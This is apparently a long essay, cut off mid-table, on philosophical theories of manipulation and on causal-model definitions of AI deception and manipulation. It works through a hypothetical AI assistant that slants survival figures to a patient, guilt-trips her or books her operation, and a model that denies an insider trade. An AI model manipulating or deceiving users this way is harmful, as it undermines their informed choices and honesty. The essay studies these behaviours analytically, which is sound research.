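Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what its target would otherwise have wanted. This covers lies and rhetorical tricks, but Noggle doubts that it covers appeals to emotion. His example is a television advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. The advertisement insinuated that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a paradigm of political manipulation, although its appeal to fear does not seem deceptive.

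Noggle's 1996 account extends the idea of deception beyond belief. On this account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what one thinks there is reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most in the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear example, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational jealousy.

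This account deals well with the innocent cases that caused trouble for bypassing. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a friend will feel as sad as the situation merits, moves the friend towards the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". Barnhill shows how the same idea separates cases that otherwise look alike:

- Mike makes Janice feel guilty about her holiday, which is manipulation. If he instead made her feel guilty about embezzling money from her employer, by telling her that it was wrong, it would not be.
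- Someone who bakes cookies before showing a house to buyers manipulates them. A baker who puts fresh cookies by an open window does not manipulate passers-by, because the smell of cookies is an acceptable reason to buy cookies.

On Noggle's account, whether the surgeon manipulates his patient depends on whether he is trying to improve or degrade her position as a decision-maker. Suppose she thinks her chance of survival is 75% when it is really 90%. If he mentions survival to correct her excessive fear, he does not manipulate her. If she were already certain that she would be fine, and he used the same words to make her more confident, he would be manipulating her.

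Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on the manipulator's own standards. Noggle (1996) and Claudia Mills hold that a manipulator tries to induce what he himself regards as a faulty state of mind or a bad reason. Jason Hanna thinks the state must actually be faulty. If a surgeon sincerely but wrongly believes that his patient is too frightened and tries to calm her, he does not manipulate her on Noggle's and Mills's view, but he may on Hanna's.

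Barnhill thinks that making someone fall short of an ideal isn't enough for manipulation. Suppose an adviser tells a president that invading another country would get him re-elected, knowing that this will make him more selfish than he ought to be. This looks to her like bad advice rather than manipulation. Her definition therefore requires that the victim fall short in ways that are typically not in the victim's self-interest, or likely not to be in the present context. She also excludes plain lying and simply overpowering someone's will, and admits that readers may find these exclusions ad hoc.

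The hardest cases for the trickery view are charm and emotional blackmail. Suppose a friend says he will sulk for a week unless you come to his party. He means it, you believe him, and you go. Your belief is true, and wanting to avoid a week of sulking isn't irrational. In a similar example from Cohen, a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. The father gives because his children are watching and his hand is already in his pocket. He wouldn't have given in the street a minute earlier, but he acts on values he really holds.

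Noggle could reply by drawing on his later work, where he counts a nudge as trickery if it makes an irrelevant fact more salient. He applies this to the cafeteria, where the position of the salad is not a reason to eat it. The beggar's timing could count as trickery for the same reason. Cohen answers that choosing the food in front of you is sensible when you have a short lunch break and limited attention. He adds that if such a small lapse counts as falling short, then many harmless influences must count as well.

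### Pressure short of coercion

Emotional blackmail fits much better with the idea that manipulation is a kind of pressure, which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In their example, which falls between persuasion and force, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug. She is not convinced that she should take it, but she agrees because refusing would be awkward and she wants a good relationship with him.

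This account depends on a difference of degree. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver place the boundary with coercion where the incentives become so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. It is less clear how much awkwardness separates persuasion from manipulation.

Iago is an obvious counterexample, since he misleads Othello without threatening him. Most defenders of the account therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even that claim may be too strong. In another of Barnhill's examples, you and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale, and he says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" You don't believe he will hurt you, but you let go. The stranger has pressured you without coercing you, but Barnhill thinks he has intimidated rather than manipulated you.

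The surgeon does not pressure his patient by giving her the survival figure, but he does if he sighs and looks at his watch when she hesitates, whichever figure he has given.

Defining manipulation as trickery *or* pressure covers both Iago and the doctor. Joel Rudinow gave roughly this analysis in 1978, when he argued that a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on a supposed weakness. But the definition does not explain why a single word applies to two such different things. Klenk adds that it inherits the mistakes of each part. If the pressure definition wrongly includes the stranger at the sale, so does this one.

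### What the tactics might have in common

Noggle argues in his 2025 book that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure produces *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. An example of the second is a parent who believes her son should not have a new phone but buys it to stop the nagging. The theory explains this case well, but it is less convincing when a parent gives in because she judges that a peaceful house is worth the price of a phone. It must then say either that she did act against her better judgement or that her son did not manipulate her, and neither seems obviously right.

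According to Massimo Renzo (2025), a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view, manipulation uses her capacity to reason rather than bypassing it. Because acting for the wrong reason is enough, someone can be manipulated into making the right choice. The patient who reads her AI assistant's slanted message is right to accept the operation, but she accepts because of one-sided stories. If the assistant intended this, Renzo could say that it manipulated her.

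The difficulty is deciding which reasons matter. The true odds give the patient good reason to accept, but what she believes before anyone talks to her gives her good reason to decline. A surgeon whose wording gets her to accept therefore helps her respond to the first set of reasons and interferes with her response to the second.

Moti Gorin shares the concern with reasons but puts more weight on the manipulator's motives. He imagines Jacques, who believes that life without God is not worth living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments through, accepts them, and kills himself. His reasoning is not impaired, but James has manipulated him. Gorin concludes that manipulation does not have to bypass or subvert reason.

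In Gorin's definition, A manipulates B by deliberately influencing B, without coercion, to do something, where at least one of the following holds:

1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates A.
3. B's reason does motivate A, but A leads B to act for some other reason.
4. A uses a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons.

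Gorin lists framing effects under the fourth condition, so he would say that the surgeon manipulates his patient, whatever the surgeon's motives.

Cohen objects to Gorin's definition because a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder does not reliably track reasons either. He also describes David, who truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, hoping that she will bring her friend. Cohen thinks this hope would not matter if Dina had asked David whether to go, but that David would be manipulating her if he sought her out knowing that she was attracted to him. But Gorin's definition does not mention who started the conversation. Cohen concludes that people must already have a sense of what manipulation is to apply the definition correctly.

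The condition about motives is hard to apply to AI assistants. If an assistant gives good advice only because good advice earns a high reward, then arguably the person's reasons do not motivate it. All its advice would then count as manipulative, even the honest figures. Cohen makes a similar point about people, that if everyone were a strict egoist, all good advice would have an ulterior motive, and it would be unhelpful to call all of it manipulation.

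On Klenk's account of the negligent manipulator, manipulation depends instead on why the influencer chose a particular means. Influence that aims at some effect is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons does not explain that choice. The surgeon manipulates his patient if he mentions survival because that gets more people to agree, but not if he does so because he thinks it makes the odds easier to understand. Klenk's best case is software that tries several versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. That version may rely on deceptive design even though nobody intended to trick anyone. Klenk also allows a reading that considers the method's function rather than anyone's intentions.

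This account has trouble with the innocent cases too. Someone who dresses up for an interview usually chooses her clothes because they will impress, not because they reveal reasons to hire her, and Klenk says that this does not look like manipulation. Cohen has a case that seems to cause the opposite problem. Michael offers Rachel excellent career advice because it is excellent. He plans to follow it himself, but he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks flatly to keep her from guessing his plan. Cohen thinks that Michael is acting manipulatively. It is hard for Klenk to agree, because Michael speaks flatly so that Rachel can respond to good reasons.

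All these accounts concern what happens in someone's mind, but people can also manipulate someone by changing the situation. In Rudinow's story, Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic and the admitting officer refuses him. Smith climbs a water tower, misleading the police about the danger, and they bring him back and recommend that the clinic admit him. The officer, however, may understand what Smith is doing and still have no better option than to admit him. An AI assistant could do something similar by booking the patient's operation and cancelling her other plans, so that it became harder for her to decline. This would change her choice without changing her estimate of the risk.

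### Doing without a definition

Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that the search for a definition fails because the concept is "combinatorially vague". Ulterior motives, pressure, deceptiveness, shrewdness and an appeal to non-rational impulses are all relevant to manipulation, but none is necessary or sufficient, and nobody can say exactly which combinations are enough. Barnhill finds this view tempting, but offers her own account.

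Cohen's 2025 book develops the idea into a theory. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that an influence is manipulation to the extent that it resembles the paradigm cases. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cluster. The metaphor is more apt when, among other things, the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent, has unwanted effects on the target, or departs from what one would expect in the situation. Many of these features come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. The surgeon exploits a known bias without telling his patient, but patients expect surgeons to have a view about what they should do, and she may be glad of the result. His case would probably fall somewhere in the middle.

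The cluster view is hard to refute, partly because it predicts that some cases will be disputed. It also fits the evidence, since the counterexamples to every definition rest on judgements about single cases that philosophers do not all share. Noggle, for example, says that a psychologist who uses conditioning to align a patient's desires with the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do is practising therapy, not manipulation. Cohen thinks that some therapy is both. However, the cluster view treats manipulation as a matter of degree without giving a court or a developer a way to decide how much is too much.

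Some philosophers think practical work can go on without settling this. Barnhill argued in 2022 that it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted a complaint of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks a law needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. His working definition is that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not *sufficiently* engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Cohen replies that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms about influence, which no definition captures.

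The dispute continues. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, due in September 2026, in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other's theories. Four more authors are to comment on the exchange in March 2027.

### What AI papers have borrowed

Researchers who write about AI have mostly combined several of these accounts instead of choosing one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) is the clearest example, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) builds on an earlier combination. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) is closest to the trickery account, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) combines hidden influence with bypassing.

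| Paper | What it takes manipulation to involve | Source or closest match |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment of Language Agents* | Bypassing reason, trickery or pressure | Noggle's survey of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Earlier literature, no single account |
| *Strengthening the EU AI Act* | Incentive and intent, with doubts about covertness | *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* |
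| Klenk | Indifference to revealing reasons | His own earlier work, with related ideas in Gorin, Mills and Baron |
| *Manipulation and the AI Act* | Deception or trickery, in which bad reasons serve as well as good ones | Noggle's encyclopedia entry; the point about reasons is very close to Mills |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Often covert influence that exploits vulnerabilities and avoids scrutiny | Closest to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, and to bypassing |

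Klenk reports that *Alignment of Language Agents* defines manipulation broadly because a design that guards against more things is safer. But he thinks combined definitions are hard to design for. For example, a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but does nothing about pressure.

### Which features a causal model could contain

A causal model can have a variable for anything that varies, including what a person knows about a message, what she would lose by refusing, and what the agent stands to gain. Accounts of manipulation differ in how much they require beyond such variables.

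| Account | Feature it relies on | Could a causal model contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | The target's reasoning | The route, yes; whether the route is rational, only if someone says so |
| Hidden influence | The influence, and the target's awareness of it | Yes, once someone specifies what must be hidden |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Barnhill) | A norm for beliefs, desires and emotions | False beliefs, yes; inappropriate emotions, only with the norm |
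| Pressure | The influence, and the cost of refusing | Yes, apart from where manipulation starts and coercion takes over |
| Mistake (Noggle 2025) | A norm, including the target's own better judgement | A gap between her judgement and her choice, yes; other mistakes, as for trickery |
| Renzo | The influencer's intention, and the target's response to reasons | The intention, yes; which reasons count, no |
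| Gorin | The influencer's motives, or a means that does not track reasons | Motives, partly; which considerations are reasons, no |
| Klenk | Why the influencer chose the means | Yes, given a definition of revealing a reason |
| Ackerman, Cohen | No single feature | Many of the features, but not how to weigh them |

Barnhill's pairs of cases show how much can depend on the norm. The smell of cookies seems to affect a house buyer and someone passing a bakery in the same way, so models of the two cases might look the same. But a model could include the fact that the smell is evidence about the cookies and not about the house. Here a test of whether someone's choice responds to relevant facts might replace the norm.

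The two cases of guilt are harder to tell apart in the same way. A model would need a variable for whether Janice had done something wrong and a rule for how guilty a person should feel about it.

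## Testing for truth, awareness and reasons in a causal model

Deception is the easiest kind of objectionable influence to define formally. Few people dispute that beliefs should be true, whereas there is no agreed rule for how guilty a person should feel. A causal model can represent the rule about beliefs with only a variable for the fact and one for the belief.

### Deception as causing a false belief

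Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, turned a common philosophical definition of deception into a causal one. According to the philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. The formal version uses a causal game. A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $p$ when three conditions hold:

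1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision.
2. $T$ believes $p$, and $p$ is false.
3. $S$ does not believe $p$.

Intention has roughly the counterfactual sense described earlier, and the condition about $S$'s own belief excludes honest mistakes.

The paper defines belief by behaviour. $T$ believes $p$ if $T$ acts as it would after observing that $p$ is true, and would act differently after observing that $p$ is false. This means we can apply the definition to a system without knowing how it represents anything.

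In one of the paper's games, $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. $S$ knows which, but $T$ doesn't. $S$ either retreats or defends, and $T$ then decides whether to attack. $T$ gets 1 for attacking a weak opponent or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. $S$ gets 2 if $T$ does not attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

Suppose $S$ always defends, and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats. Neither can do better by changing policy. A weak $S$ gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because $T$ would attack. $T$ learns nothing from seeing $S$ defend, so it still thinks $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and does not attack.

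If $S$ is in fact weak, it deceives $T$. It defends in order to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and get 3 if $T$ were going to hold back anyway. $T$ acts as if it had observed that $S$ is strong, and would have attacked after observing that $S$ is weak. So $T$ has a false belief, in the behavioural sense. $S$ doesn't share it. (In the behavioural sense $S$ has no belief about its own strength, because it defends whatever its type.)

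The patient who reads her assistant's slanted message puts her chance of survival at 97%, when it is really 90%, and accepts the operation. Surprisingly, the definition doesn't count this as deception. She would decline if she thought the chance was 80% or lower, so she believes that it is higher than 80%, which is true. She doesn't believe, in the behavioural sense, that it is at least 95%, because she would also accept after observing that it is 90%, so nothing she does depends on that proposition.

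Suppose she also has to decide whether to rewrite her will, and would do so before any operation with a survival rate below 95%. After reading the slanted message she leaves the will alone, so she has a false belief in the behavioural sense too. But the assistant gains nothing from what she does about the will. Her decision to leave it alone is a side effect, so the condition about intention fails and the message still isn't deceptive.

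The definition works better when the odds are bad. Suppose a clinic rewards the assistant for every patient who accepts, and the assistant knows that this patient's true chance is 60%. It sends the slanted message and she accepts, although she would have declined if she had seen the real figure. All three conditions hold, so this counts as deception. If her true chance had been 90%, the assistant would have sent the same message for the same reason, but the definition would not count it as deception.

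### True statements and accurate beliefs

The definition concerns what the target ends up believing, so a signaller can deceive while saying only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. If the listener concludes that the flight is dangerous, and the speaker knows that it isn't, this is deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models used strategic phrasing to change how people would read legislation, while remaining literally accurate.

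The slanted message goes undetected for a different reason, which is that the patient acts on a true belief. One could instead measure how far her estimate is from the facts. It is 2 points off after she reads the figures, 7 after the slanted message, and 15 if the assistant stays silent. A rule to choose the message that leaves her estimate most accurate would favour the figures. But a rule against making her beliefs less accurate would allow the slanted message, because it leaves her closer to the truth than silence does.

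A lie can also produce a more accurate belief than the truth. Suppose another patient distrusts official statistics and subtracts five points from any survival rate she hears. If the assistant truthfully tells her 90%, she believes 85%. If it falsely tells her 95%, she believes 90%, which is correct, but most people would still object to the lie.

A test of accuracy can't assess a change in what someone values. An assistant could leave the patient's estimate at 75% but make her dread life without the operation, so that she values that life at 70 instead of 80 and accepts the operation. If the assistant has really changed what she wants, there may be no fact that her new preference misrepresents. Partly for this reason, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats deception as a special case of manipulation, since manipulation doesn't have to involve false beliefs.

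### Deception without intention

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions or beliefs, so some have tried to define deception without them. *Alignment of Language Agents* borrows a definition from biologists who study animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant $X$, but $X$ is false. The paper adds that withholding a signal can count, because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. For example, an insurer's assistant that saved money whenever a patient declined treatment could deceive her by not mentioning the 90% survival rate.

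This definition requires that the signaller benefit, where other definitions require intention. An untrue statement that doesn't benefit the system is an error. The authors think this is useful because designers control what benefits the system, so they may be able to prevent deception even if they can't prevent every error. It doesn't matter whether the receiver benefits, so white lies count as deception.

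*AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, develops this idea. It defines a signal as deceptive if the signaller gains or could gain from the receiver's action, the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, and that belief does not match what the signaller believes. The belief may be true. Suppose the assistant wrongly thinks that the patient's chance of survival is 60%, and persuades her that it is 90%, which happens to be correct. The assistant has deceived her under the survey's definition, but not under the one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. The survey's definition seems better here, since the assistant was trying to mislead her and failed only by luck.

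The survey's definition also covers the slanted message, since the patient believes 97% and her assistant believes 90%. However, she believes 88% after reading the figures, which also differs from the assistant's 90%. Any tolerance between 2 and 7 points would separate the two messages, but the definition doesn't specify one. The definition is also not entirely consistent, because for a long series of signals it compares the receiver's beliefs with the truth rather than with the sender's beliefs.

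These definitions avoid intention, but the survey's definition still depends on what the signaller believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. It argues that this test is often harder to apply to language models than to humans or animals. A change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and models tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If an assistant wrote a slanted message after reading that it was working for a clinic, it would be unclear whether the assistant believed the message, disbelieved it, or was playing a salesman.

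### What makes a misleading message deceitful

Other recent work keeps intention as a criterion but requires better evidence of it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that produces a statement by tossing two coins. One coin determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the system doesn't choose the false report because of its effect on anyone.

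Shkolnikov separates several claims that people tend to run together when a language model misleads someone:

- *The model produced a misleading output.* Language models often choose each word partly at random, so a model can strongly favour the truthful answer and still give the false one.
- *The model favoured the misleading output.* One can check this by comparing the scores that it gives to the possible continuations.
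- *The model favoured it because misleading someone paid.* Suppose the model may or may not have made an insider trade, and must then say whether it did. Denying a trade that took place protects the model's gains, but confessing to one that never took place gains nothing. If the model favours the falsehood only when it pays, the advantage probably contributes to the preference.
- *The model came up with the strategy itself.* It may instead have taken the strategy from its training data or from the prompt, as a person might read out a misleading script.

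In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without the mechanism people propose to explain it. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect whether a model prefers the deceptive option. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the distinctions don't depend on its experiments.

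To help explain why the patient's assistant sends a slanted message, one could tell it that she has already signed the consent form and see whether it still leaves out the deaths. If it does, it may just have learned a cheerful style. But the cause of the slant makes little difference to the patient, who reads the same stories and forms the same estimate either way.

### Telling her how the assistant chose the message

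A better test for the patient's case might ask whether the message would survive exposure. Alan Strudler's idea, that manipulative influence works only because its target is unaware of the chain of events behind it, translates naturally into an intervention. Add a node $K$ for what the patient knows about how the assistant chose its message, with an arrow into her belief. Normally $K$ is "nothing". The test sets it to "everything" and checks whether her choice stays the same:

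$$C_{m} = C_{m,\,K=\text{everything}}$$

Suppose someone tells her how the assistant chose each message. She learns that, for the slanted one, the assistant looked for recoveries and left out the deaths because this would get her to accept.

| Message | Estimate when unaware | Estimate when told | Choice when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures both ways, with source | 88% | 88% | accepts |
| Slanted message | 97% | 78% | declines |

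The slanted message fails the test and the figures pass, as most people would want. The test also requires no theory of good reasoning. It only requires knowing how she would respond, which an experimenter could in principle find out by disclosing the tactic to some patients and not others.

But the result depends on what "everything" includes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that people may not know a system's decision procedure, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it's unclear which of these matter. Suppose the assistant shares the patient's utility function and slants its messages only when the operation is worth having. If she learned this whole policy, she would realise that a slanted message means her chance is above 80% and would accept, so the message would pass the test. It would fail if she learned only how the assistant selected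 the stories.

The test can also classify honest messages as manipulation. A patient might believe that all AI systems are trying to sell her something. When she learns that an AI chose which study to show her, her estimate drops from 88% to 79% and she declines. The figures had persuaded her only because she didn't know where they came from. One could reply that her suspicion is unreasonable and that the test should use a reasonable patient instead, but then the test would need a theory of good reasoning after all.

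The result also depends on how close her decision is. If life without the operation were worth 70 to her, she would still accept at 78%, and the slanted message would pass, even though the disclosure had lowered her estimate just as much. Counting any drop in the estimate as a failure would be too strict, because people might well trust a doctor's explanation slightly less after learning that he had rehearsed it, and that hardly shows that he manipulated them.

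Guilt trips are a more serious problem, as they are for any account based on hidden influence. Suppose the assistant writes, "Your children will be heartbroken if you don't even try." The patient's estimate stays at 75%, but the guilt she would feel lowers the value of declining to 70, so she accepts. Telling her that the assistant wrote this to make her feel guilty doesn't change her decision, because she already knew that when she read it, so the guilt trip passes the test.

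*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says covertness "seems likely to be a prerequisite" for manipulation. It treats an influence that someone knows about as persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't, which would make the guilt trip coercion. But the paper also follows a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and the patient can still decline. She would feel bad about declining, but many people feel bad about reasonable decisions that disappoint their families.

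### Whether her belief follows the facts

Another kind of test is meant to detect whether the patient is responding to reasons. One version is whether her belief would have been different if the facts had been different. This requires a node for her true chance of survival, with an arrow from it to the assistant's message. The results depend on the assistant's policy.

| Assistant's policy | Her estimate if the true chance is 90% | Her estimate if it is 60% |
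|---|---|---|
| Always sends the figures | 88% | about 60% |
| Always sends the slanted message | 97% | 97% |
| Slants if the operation is worth having, otherwise stays silent | 97% | 75% |

The test flags the assistant that always slants, because its message produces the same belief whatever the facts are. But it passes the assistant that slants only when the operation is worth having, because the patient's estimate does change with her true chance. Requiring her estimate to match the facts as well as vary with them would bring back the accuracy test and its problem with useful lies.

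Another version of the test holds the facts fixed and changes the quality of the message. For example, it could replace the study behind the figures with the clinic owner's survey of twelve patients. A careful patient would lower her estimate. A patient who never checks sources would still believe 88%, so the honest figures would fail the test for her. The figures would fail for most people most of the time, because people routinely accept what a credible source tells them.

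This version is harder to apply to arguments than to evidence. A study could have found something else, but a valid argument could not have been invalid, so one has to replace it with a different argument that looks similar. The result of the test then depends on the replacement, since a patient might notice a crude fallacy but miss a subtle one. Some manipulation also passes the test whichever replacement one chooses. Jacques's cousin gives him the best arguments against God in the hope that he will kill himself, and Jacques might reject any bad argument.

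### Which responses count as reasoning

Even if an experimenter could measure every response the patient might have, they would still have to decide which ones were reasoning. Suppose they try several changes to the slanted message, with these (invented) results:

| Change to the slanted message | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Half as many recovery stories | 91% |
| The same stories in dull prose | 86% |
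| Narrators thirty years older than she is | 88% |

It seems reasonable for her to be more confident after reading about more recoveries, unless she should have realised that the assistant could find as many as it liked. The style of the prose seems irrelevant, although a detailed story might be more credible than a vague one. She may be making a sensible inference from the narrators' age, since younger patients may survive more often, or she may just identify with people like her.

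A causal model can help with some of this. If age affects survival in the model and hair colour doesn't, an experimenter can check whether she also responds to the narrators' hair colour. If she responds to it as much as to their age, she is probably identifying with them. More generally, one could count a response as reasoning only if the feature she responds to carries information about the fact in question. This rule works fairly well for factual beliefs.

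The rule doesn't determine how *much* she should respond. The standard answer is that she should update her estimate by Bayes' rule, taking into account how the assistant chose what to show her. By this standard the slanted message should barely move her, since an assistant that wants her to accept could find ten survivors whether the true chance was 90% or 60%. But few people update by Bayes' rule even when they are trying to reason well, so nearly all successful advice would fail a test that required it. A weaker standard would have to specify which departures from Bayes' rule are acceptable, and the structural functions can't settle that because they describe only how she does respond.

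The standard also applies only to beliefs. If the assistant makes her dread life without the operation, probability theory can't determine whether her dread is excessive.

### Crossing a person's boundary

One approach tries to avoid deciding what counts as reasoning by using the boundary between a person and the rest of the world. In a causal model, a variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables such that, once their values are known, nothing else in the model gives any further information about that variable. A cell's membrane is an approximate example.

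Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, uses this idea to define the boundary of a living system. He divides the world into four parts that change over time: the environment $E$, the system's interior or "viscera" $V$, a passive boundary $P$ that the environment mainly controls (the system's perceptions), and an active boundary $A$ that the interior mainly controls (its actions). If the boundary is perfect, the environment can affect the interior only through perceptions. He measures departures from this as "infiltration":

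$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) = \mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\;\mathrm{Mut}_{W^{\omega}\sim\phi}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid (V_t,A_t,P_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Mut}$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula measures how much the present state of the environment helps predict the system's next interior state and actions when its present interior, actions and perceptions are already known. $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines these measurements over time, for example by averaging them, and $\phi$ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world.

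In the comments under a post by Ward and colleagues on reward hacking, Chris Lakin proposed that infiltration could define manipulation more or less objectively. He was dissatisfied with the idea of covert influence, because any message could appeal to somebody's biases. He compared a person to a bacterium, which lets some molecules in through channels it controls. Influence that enters this way is acceptable, but influence that pierces the membrane is not. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* generalizes the proposal, defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. It concedes that real boundaries leak, since people can't, for example, fully control which viruses they breathe in.

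Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the post, replied that any information a person receives changes their brain state. He accepted that manipulation might turn out to be a kind of membrane penetration, but said it is hard to define the membrane so that covert influence bypasses it and other information does not, since both come in through the eyes and ears.

The patient's case supports his point. The figures and the slanted message both appear on a screen and affect her belief only through what she sees. Someone who already knew the state of her eyes and brain could not predict her next thought any better by knowing what was on the screen, so infiltration is zero in both cases. It is also zero for the guilt trip, and even for a subliminal advertisement, which still has to reach her eyes. Drugging her or altering her brain directly would count as infiltration. Forbidding these acts is important, but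 they are a small part of what people mean by manipulation. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly argued that it isn't much comfort to know an attacker can get in only through the normal channels.

The boundary could be drawn further in. The same post suggests that a person's interpretation or cognition is an informational boundary, as their skin is a physical one. If the boundary were the patient's deliberation, any influence that reached her belief without passing through it would be infiltration. But measuring this would require first deciding which of her mental processes are deliberation, a question the proposal was meant to avoid.

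Critch suggests a different way to distinguish good boundary crossings from bad ones. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's own decision rule operate, and that rule opens Bailey's boundary, the crossing doesn't violate the boundary. The idea is appealing and seems close to what people mean by respecting someone's autonomy. But a decision rule in his sense only describes what the system does, and he says that a good fit between rule and system doesn't show that the system decides well. If the patient's rule is to believe vivid stories, an assistant that sends her vivid stories acts in accordance with it.

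There is also disagreement about whether Markov blankets can represent the boundaries of things that move. When a grasshopper jumps, the variables that surround it change, so no fixed set of them can be its boundary. Abram Demski raised this objection but later withdrew it, and others have suggested that a more general definition of the blanket could solve the problem. The disagreement doesn't affect the patient's case, since her eyes are part of her boundary on any account.

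### A definition with several conditions

Since each test misses something, it is natural to combine them. *Alignment of Language Agents* does this in its definition of manipulation. A language agent's communication is manipulative if the human registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits it, and if at least one of the following caused the response:

1. The human's rational deliberation has been bypassed.
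2. The human has adopted a faulty mental state.
3. The human is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if the human doesn't comply.

The definition doesn't require intent. The condition about pressure is the easiest to check in a causal model, by removing the cost and seeing whether the human still complies. The condition about faulty mental states reduces to a truth test for beliefs, but needs a further norm for desires and emotions. For the condition about deliberation, the paper itself says it's unclear what counts as bypassing.

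The definition covers the guilt trip that passed the awareness test if the patient's guilt is excessive or the assistant imposes it as a penalty for refusing. It covers the slanted message only if 97% counts as a faulty estimate when the truth is 90%. Anyone who calls 97% faulty has to explain why 88% isn't.

The definition also covers a lot that seems harmless. A sad story plays on the reader's emotions, a joke may depend on a false belief that lasts until the punchline, and a plot twist misleads the audience. The paper suggests that an agent could fall outside the definition in some of these cases by making clear that it is providing entertainment, but acknowledges that the breadth is a disadvantage. A broad definition is sensible for monitoring a system, but someone still has to review the cases and decide which are objectionable.

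The definition seems too narrow in one respect. It requires a benefit to the agent, so it would exclude guilt trips that a language model has merely learned from novels.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

All the tests so far assume that the target has a false belief, is unaware of a tactic or has reasoned badly. An example from economics suggests that influence can be troubling even when none of these is true.

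*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%.

The prosecutor can order any investigation, but the judge knows exactly which one he ordered, and he must report the result honestly. If he orders none, she always acquits. If he orders one that reveals the truth, she convicts in 30% of cases.

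The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. Suppose that in 100 cases, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, she correctly infers that the probability of guilt is 30 out of 60, or 50%, and convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

The judge reasons correctly. She updates by Bayes' rule, so her estimate of guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, is still 30%. The method works because she switches from acquitting to convicting at 50%, so the prosecutor gains by giving her evidence that only just raises her estimate to that point. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion in this tradition as influencing behaviour by providing information, and focuses on people who understand how the information is generated and respond rationally.

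The tests give these results when the evidence points to guilt:

| Test | Does the prosecutor fail it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
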